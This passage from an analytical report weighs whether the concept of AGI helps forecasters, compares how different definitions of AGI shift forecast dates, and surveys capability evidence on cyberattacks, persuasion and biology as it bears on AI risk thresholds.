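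The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, and they also took AGI more seriously. When the institute asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, experts gave 9% and superforecasters 1%. Irving would expect this pattern.

The AI experts' advantage over superforecasters may not mean much, because domain experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, where optimism was a mistake. Experts expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with 0.32 million for superforecasters, and the real figure was about 0.01 million. People who know a technology well may tend to be optimistic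 about it, in which case AI experts did better because optimism happened to be right about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, though both formulas benefited from questions about rare events that didn't occur. The institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on these short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risks, including AI. Those beliefs are only a rough stand-in for how someone thinks about AGI, but if thinking in terms of AGI had given people a large advantage, one might have expected some correlation.

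### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

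A reader's comment under the post makes this look less dramatic than five years of progress in a few weeks. The set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points, and the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved one problem, though together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast was still clearly too low, but by about three problems.

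The panel may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. The panel's median dates for AI to beat the superforecasters were 2028 or later, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched them. This doesn't prove the panel wrong yet, because its dates were for AI to beat the superforecasters, not match them.

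In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asks these panellists when AGI will arrive, so they know the term. Knowing it clearly isn't enough to predict the rate of progress, although Irving's argument only requires that it helps.

A survey by AI Digest comes closer to comparing people by how they think about AGI. In it, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed the results. The respondents also said when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half expected it by 2030.

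The respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder predictions about benchmarks, but they weren't more accurate. On the benchmarks related to AI research, they averaged −0.014 and those who expected HLMI later averaged 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

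This is a fair test of whether expecting AGI soon makes someone a better short-term forecaster, and in 2025 it didn't. It isn't a test of the concept itself, because 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040 and presumably nearly all of them thought about AI in such terms. Epoch AI adds that people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. That disagreement explained a large part of the difference between Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil, who expected it to take decades.

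The respondents as a whole did well on some questions and badly on others. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But although they took AGI more seriously than almost anyone else, they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They forecast $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, who tries to avoid the word "AGI", came third out of the 421. She had thought about advanced AI for years, so she may have dropped the word but kept what she had learnt from the idea. Her later record is more mixed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that her January forecast of how long a software task AI could handle by the end of the year already looked clearly too cautious in early March.

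### The record of people who expected AGI

The most celebrated successful forecast is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that he "got it all right" before listing what he got wrong. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. His Diplomacy forecast was about three years too late, on the sort of question where someone who expects AGI should have an advantage.

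*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the essay:

| Predictions for | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The original gives 8 and 6 as the last two totals, but its rows add up to 9 and 7.)

This is impressive for predictions about things that mostly didn't exist when he wrote. His share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect for years further ahead. But nobody knows how many of the 35 a well-informed person in 2021 would have got right by thinking about language models without thinking about AGI.

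Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of AI progress. He published it with Lifland and others in April 2025. In it, AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged and on the baseline used for coding tasks. It is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power, which the group considers a less direct sign of what AI can do. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 66% of the pace shown on a graph the group had published, but the graph contained an error. Compared with a central trajectory from the group's actual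 model, progress was at 104%.

Some of the scenario's clearest misses were about software. It had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was higher than forecast, at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025 compared with the scenario's $18 billion. One of the graders later wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since pulled further ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the numbers behind each grade and their verdict isn't flattering, which lessens the concern that they were lenient in grading their own work.

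Another well-known essay, *Situational Awareness*, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

Less famous enthusiasts have overestimated progress by more. *2025 in AI predictions* records a prediction that AI would score 75% on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%. In 2022, a reader of Steinhardt's first results suggested raising a charity fund to bet a lot of money on "AGI by 2025", so that forecasters would have to take fast progress seriously. The fund would have lost all its money under most definitions of AGI.

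So the people who expected AGI made mistakes in both directions. They typically expected things too early, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament mistakenly thought large advances very unlikely. The superforecasters' error was worse for anyone trying to prepare, because someone who gave an olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance probably wouldn't have planned for it, whereas planning for it a year or two early would have left them ready. But the general-purpose forecaster could have avoided that error just as well as someone who expected AGI.

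### Other reasons for a good record

We remember forecasters because they were right. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviews Kokotajlo about predictions she calls "frighteningly accurate". *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) was never likely to lead to a similar interview, since it starts with a grade of "probably D" for predicting that a post written by AI would become popular on LessWrong in 2022. If 200 people wrote scenarios in 2021 and each had a 2% chance of doing strikingly well by luck, we should expect four to do so, and those are the ones we would read about. Kokotajlo's predictions were specific enough that luck probably doesn't explain all of their accuracy, but we can't tell how much it explains without knowing how many others tried.

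Simple extrapolation could also account for some of the success. Trend lines proved hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, and a forecaster can draw one through past scores without any opinion about general intelligence. MATH didn't have much of a trend in 2021, but forecasters could draw on the history of other benchmarks. A commenter on Steinhardt's first report mentioned an earlier language test on which AI scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. A task-by-task forecaster who had studied how scores on new benchmarks usually change could have given 50% on MATH a reasonable chance without appealing to generality.

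Forecasts also depended on knowledge of the field, and the choice of concept hardly matters when only some forecasters have seen the answer. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% that same summer. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters failed to anticipate this result, and that the AI experts may have done better partly because they had heard about it in time. One participant skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before it became public.

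Knowledge of AI is harder to account for, though, because the concept of AGI may have led people to acquire it. In 2021 most people had no reason to read papers about language models, but someone who thought such models might be a step towards AGI had an excellent one. If the term helped in this way, comparing only people who know equally much about AI would hide the benefit. I think this is the best case for Irving's counterfactual. The word may have done little to improve anyone's reasoning about a benchmark, but it could have affected who looked at it in the first place. Even so, this argument is about 2022, when few people paid attention to language models, and by 2026 nobody needs the word "AGI" to take an interest in them.

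The records, mainly Steinhardt's MMLU forecast, support the importance of expecting broad improvement from general-purpose systems. They don't show that people who also thought in terms of AGI made better forecasts than people who didn't.

### How to test the effect of the concept

An experiment could separate the effects by randomly assigning people with similar forecasting records and knowledge of AI to one of three methods. Some would begin each forecast by writing how far AI is from AGI and what that implies for the question. Others would write about how general-purpose systems are improving, without using "AGI" or a substitute for it. The rest would consider only the history of the relevant task. Everyone would see the same data and answer the same questions, and a trend line would provide a baseline.

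The difference between the group that used "AGI" and the group that used "general-purpose systems" would measure what the term adds, and the difference between the second group and the task-by-task group would measure what the idea of generality adds. Some questions would have to have distant dates and some would have to be about whole jobs, because a belief in eventual human-level AI should matter most for those. A second version should give people no data and let them do their own research, to test whether the concept changes what they look up.

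The study would need hundreds of questions. Suppose the term improves the average Brier score by 0.02, and the difference between the two groups' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 441 questions. In practice they would need more, because AI questions aren't independent. For example, GPT-4 set new records on both MATH and MMLU within a few months, so anyone who foresaw GPT-4's abilities would have scored well on both questions.

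Nobody seems to have run a study like this. The closest is probably a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This could show which facts the disagreement depends on, but the two groups differed in much more than their concepts. A RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations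 and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. Something besides knowledge must explain that, and one possibility is the concepts they use.

It is also too late to find people who have never heard of AGI, and asking someone not to use the word for an hour only weakly imitates having dropped it in 2022. Old forecasts avoid part of this problem. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote down their reasons, and independent readers could sort these by whether they relied on AGI, on general-purpose systems or on the single task, then compare the forecast scores of each group. Some reasons would fit none of these categories, such as one participant's argument for a higher MATH forecast, which was simply that everyone in Steinhardt's contest had guessed far too low the year before.

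## How the choice of definition changes the forecast date

Most of the forecasts that have come due were about benchmark scores, which anyone can look up. Forecasting when AGI will arrive first requires an operationalisation, a rule that turns the vague term into a question with a checkable answer. For example, Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, thinks this is unlikely, but first had to work out what would count as powerful AI. Different operationalisations can lead to forecast dates that are decades apart.

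### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 round, with 738 respondents, and the 2023 round, with 2,778. The surveys use two questions to find out when respondents expect AI to outperform people at everything, and avoid the term "AGI".

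In one question, respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other question is about full automation of labour (FAOL), meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both cover what machines could do, whether or not employers would adopt them.

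The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Researchers answered in | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before any of the reasoning models that now lead the benchmarks were widely used. AI Impacts sent nearly 20,000 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find researchers.

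Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. The surveys also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and the average date for the 32 tasks in both rounds moved by only one year. Most of those tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. But of the 18 tasks that researchers had also forecast in 2016, 15 now had later dates, even though the date for HLMI, which covers every task, had moved 14 years earlier. The researchers don't seem to base their HLMI forecasts on their forecasts for individual tasks.

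### Why two similar questions get different answers

An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But the researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast FAOL 69 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, and Portfolio reports that the 56-year gap in the newest survey is also unexplained.

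Grace and colleagues mention two differences in how they asked the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war or a ban on AI research should therefore give a later date for FAOL. This probably explains some of the gap, but respondents would have to be very pessimistic for it to explain all of it. Suppose HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 if there is no major disruption. For the overall chance to be only 50%, there would have to be a 37.5% chance of a disruption that prevents it.

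The FAOL question also came after a series of questions about particular jobs. Respondents had first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. A respondent who has just been thinking about midwives has a hard case in mind, whereas "every task" doesn't bring any particular task to mind. I find this the more convincing explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it by asking the FAOL question without the list of jobs.

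A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. Logically, these are two ways of describing the same beliefs. But the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

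A forecaster could use one survey to report truthfully that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people in 2040, 2057 or 2116. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that news coverage and other writing had used dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than dates for full automation of labour (FAOL), and proposed merging the answers into a single estimate. That would stop people from picking the date they prefer. But if the two sets of answers contradict each other, a date halfway between them may not be what anyone believes.

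### A list of tests

Unlike the surveys, a forecasting site must decide whether HLMI has arrived in order to score its users, so it needs a more exact definition.

Metaculus has two long-running questions that replace AGI with a list of tests. Its "weakly general" AI is a single system that can do four things:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, used to run
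- score at least 90% on a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, from pictures of the exam pages
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play

The question about "general" AI has harder tests. The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and sound, and its judges try to catch the machine out. The system must average 90% on MMLU, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also be able to control a robot that builds a detailed model car from the instructions.

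In late July 2026, the Metaculus medians were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI.

With a list like this, two people who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still bet against each other and agree on who won. But a system has to pass every test, so the date depends on whichever test it passes last. If AI meets the exam and programming conditions in 2025 but no robot can build the car until 2032, the date is 2032, and predicting it is mainly a matter of predicting progress in robotics. AI is much better at some tasks than others, so a single lagging ability is likely to determine the date for any long list.

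Exact rules can also exclude systems for reasons that have little to do with the question's purpose. To count as weakly general, a system must have had fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data, so a model trained on the whole web could get every answer right and still fail. A system could also meet every requirement on either list without being able to do any person's job.

### A vote by experts

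In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The definition is demanding, since AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median answer was 80%. Assuming such agreement comes by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

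The 2050 date is conditional on the panel eventually agreeing. If there is an 80% chance that it will, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of agreement by 2050 is only about 40%, so the year in which it reaches 50% must be later. This calculation is rough, because the median panellist on one question may not be the median panellist on the other. The HLMI date of 2042 has no such condition, so the two dates aren't directly comparable.

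A vote has a big advantage over a list of tests because nobody has to guess in 2026 which abilities will matter in 2045. Future panellists can look at the actual systems and ignore technicalities about exam papers. But they can also change their minds about what "outperform" means, so forecasters have to predict experts' opinions as well as AI progress. A forecaster who is sure that a system will meet the definition in 2035 might sensibly answer 2045 if she expects the panel to take ten years to agree.

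This kind of question is also easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, the institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute reported as if it were the probability of the scenario. But if everyone were certain that exactly 23 out of 100 panellists would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23% and the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

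### A narrower milestone

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mostly forecasts something more specific than AGI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. As of April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was mid-2028.

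This milestone covers one kind of work, and AI that can write all of a company's software might speed up the development of better AI. It doesn't depend on tasks involving laundry or model cars. Unlike playing Montezuma's Revenge, writing software is also something a company cares about.

Nobody can observe the automated coder milestone directly, because the company has to compare two things it would never choose to do, and its engineers would presumably still be useful after the milestone had passed. The forecasters therefore need something they can measure to predict a date. They originally used METR's time horizons and estimated how long a task AI would have to complete, with an 80% success rate, to count as an automated coder. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

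Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. He was assuming that horizons double every four months, so at a steady rate this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. His median had moved by roughly a year and a half in total, from late 2029. Around a third of the shift may therefore have come from a new view of what the milestone requires, and the rest from evidence that AI was improving faster. (The group's model lets the doubling time change, so the real share could be somewhat different.)

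By August, the group was less happy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer coding uplift, which is the ratio of engineers' speed with AI to their speed without it. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles, then extend the trend. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the uplift minus one is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, engineers will be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after eighteen months. The forecasters still have to decide how much uplift an automated coder would provide, which is also difficult, but they think it is easier than choosing a time horizon.

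### Six dates side by side

| Question | Whose forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| General AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| HLMI | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if by 2100 |
| FAOL | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

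The dates span 70 years, but both the forecasters and the questions differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the definition. In at least one case, the order is the reverse of what the definitions would suggest. HLMI requires machines to be better at every task, including physical ones, while the panel's definition leaves out physical occupations, so AGI in the panel's sense should come first. The experts on the panel had also seen over a year more of AI progress. They still gave a later date, even before allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Either the panellists are more cautious or the need for a majority vote adds many years.

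### Whether the gap grows as AGI gets closer

If the argument about the drive to the Bay Area is right, the spread between definitions divided by the distance to the nearest one (w/D) should rise as AGI approaches. We can partly test this with these dates.

In July 2026, Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI was 25 months away, and its date for general AI was about 50 months after that, so the gap between the two dates was about twice the wait for the first. Sarma and colleagues say in their RAND report that forecasts on questions of this sort, including those that require robotics, have dropped from 50 years to five. They don't give separate figures for the two questions, so the earlier gap can't be calculated. But if general AI was once 50 years away, the gap was less than twice the wait for weakly general AI as long as that wait was more than 17 years, since a 17-year wait would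 leave a gap of 33 years.

Even a clear rise in the ratio wouldn't prove much, because the general question requires a robot and the weakly general one doesn't. If software improves quickly and robots improve slowly, that alone will raise the ratio, and this could happen even if AGI is far away.

Four AI Impacts surveys forecast dates for both HLMI and FAOL. The ratio of the spread (FAOL minus HLMI) to the distance (the wait for HLMI) was 1.7 in 2016 (75/45), 2.7 in 2022, 2.9 in 2023 and 3.1 in 2024. The ratio rose, as the distance argument predicts, but for different reasons. Before 2022, it rose because FAOL moved 28 years later while HLMI hardly moved. After 2022, the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 18. This would have raised the ratio to 5.8 if the spread had stayed at 104 years, but the spread nearly halved too, so the ratio rose only slightly.

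This looks more like researchers expecting faster progress overall than like researchers getting closer to milestones that stay a fixed distance apart. That fits Toner's way of measuring distance, in which faster progress shortens both the wait and the gap between milestones. The surveys are an imperfect test of either view, because HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event and most of the gap between them probably comes from the wording.

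### What remains when everyone uses the same definition

Sarma and colleagues conclude that ambiguity about definitions "drives some, but not all, disagreement" about when AGI will come. Some of the evidence they give for this is weaker than it looks. They say that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would be a good reason for it to come much later than HLMI. But the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both. They also say that framing effects can shift a date by 10 to 15 years, whereas the two ways of asking about HLMI gave answers 17 years apart. (Their figures for the 2022 and 2023 medians do match Grace and colleagues.)

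The first mistake matters because the 69-year gap is their most striking example of dates that differ by definition. Once we know that FAOL doesn't require deployment, the gap mainly shows that experts give inconsistent answers to similar questions. That is a problem for Toner's proposal to replace "AGI" with more specific terms. HLMI and FAOL are both more specific and have written definitions, yet the researchers' answers still depended heavily on which one AI Impacts asked about. Better definitions can prevent misunderstandings, but they can't make forecasts consistent when the forecasters have no stable opinion about the date.

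The other half of the RAND conclusion, that people disagree even when they use the same definition, has better support. AI Impacts notes in its summary of the 2023 survey that individuals disagreed a lot on each question. In all three surveys Grace and colleagues compare, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, though everyone had read the same definition.

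Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI for all of them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% said that such a system already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% said it was impossible. The sample is small, so 4% is just four people. The definition also doesn't specify how wide "a wide range" is, so some of the researchers may have interpreted it differently. But it is hard to explain the whole spread that way, because they also disagreed about how AI works, with 52% saying that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 19% that current methods are enough.

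Differences between forecasts are harder to attribute to definitions when the milestone is narrower. The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast for the same milestone several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point.

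In November 2026, the forecast moved sharply earlier, this time for a broader milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as arriving roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi complains that people discussing timelines often mean different things. He uses the same milestone and puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. Because the two sides share a definition, readers can see that they differ only modestly.

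In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disagrees with the AI Futures Project much more, again for reasons other than the definition. He argues that time horizons are measured on tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that real research is messier. He says data from inside OpenAI show that the length of the real tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

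The AI Futures Project's new date rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the estimate, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The two sides are extrapolating from different companies' data, and publishing the missing data would bring their dates closer together than any change to the definition would.

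## Which risks come before AGI, at it and after it

Irving thinks a forecast of AGI can't show how long people have to prepare for the dangers of AI, because specific risks almost all arise either before AGI or after it, with superintelligence. Others disagree, and one well-known argument about AI defeating humanity starts from systems that are only about as capable as people.

### What would make AGI risk-relevant

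A threshold is risk-relevant if the chance of a specific harm jumps, rather than rising steadily, when AI crosses it. The risk of a fatal car crash rises with speed, but it doesn't jump at 70 miles an hour, even where that is the speed limit. By contrast, water behind a dam can rise for weeks without harming the town below, then flood it when a few more centimetres take the water over the top.

To test AGI this way, we can choose a harm, such as an attack that cuts off a country's electricity, and compare its yearly chance just before and just after AI meets the definition. AGI is risk-relevant for that harm if meeting the definition raises the chance from 1% to 10%, but not if the chance only goes from 1% to 1.1%.

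Irving's claim would be trivially true if AGI were a single instant, because practically every risk would come before or after it. The claim has content only if AGI covers a period of time, such as the time AI takes to get from the loosest sensible definition of AGI to the strictest. Suppose twelve dangers arrive over twelve years, one a year. If that period lasts one year, about one danger arrives during it, and Irving is nearly right. If it lasts six years, about half the dangers arrive during it.

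If every definition of AGI counts, the period over which systems come to meet them has already lasted about four years. It began with ChatGPT in 2022, and as of late 2026 no system has met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Irving would shorten the period by excluding the weakest definitions as not sensible. His claim about risk therefore depends on which definitions count as "sensible", as does his claim that AGI is still in the future.

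### Harms that need only a few abilities

Some harms become possible as soon as AI has one particular ability, even if it is bad at everything else. Cyberattacks are the clearest example.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for AI systems to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, in April 2026. A month later, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

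AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two newest models then performed well above both trends.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than most real targets. They were small, nobody was defending them, the model started with access to the network, and it wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

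OpenAI's tests of Astra provide some evidence about harder targets. The company's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had.

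In one test, Astra built an attack that took over a well-protected browser when it opened a file, then ran commands on the computer running the browser. In another, it combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The "Critical" designation is OpenAI's own judgement, but it came with delays and extra restrictions, so the company had some reason not to make it lightly.

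This danger arrived before AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. On looser definitions, Astra may be AGI, as Brockman and Huang claimed, in which case the danger and AGI arrived in the same model. That overlap wouldn't make AGI relevant to this risk, because Mythos Preview could take over simulated networks months before Astra, and the abilities that leave Astra's status as AGI in doubt, such as learning a job over several months, have little to do with breaking into a browser.

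AI has also become better than experts at some kinds of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, they moved people's agreement with a political position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while AI moved it by about 13. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

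AI had an advantage over the debaters because it could put far more information into the same conversation. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write about as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. So AI didn't need to understand people more deeply than a champion debater does, and a system can have this advantage long before it is AGI.

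The study used typed conversations, typically 14 minutes long, with people who had agreed to take part, but a voter can ignore an unwanted message. The study also didn't measure whether AI changes elections. It found a superhuman ability, which is weaker evidence of danger than an observed harm would be.

The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring, though older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group.

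In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models also dated from the summer of 2025, well before Mythos Preview and Astra.

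This trial also shows why a biological threshold is hard to place. Making a virus takes hands-on skill as well as knowledge, and a model supplies only the knowledge. A trained virologist already has that skill and a novice doesn't, so the same model might help one much more than the other. The chance of an attack could therefore rise at different times for different groups, and none of those times has to coincide with the arrival of AGI.

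### Why developers' thresholds name abilities

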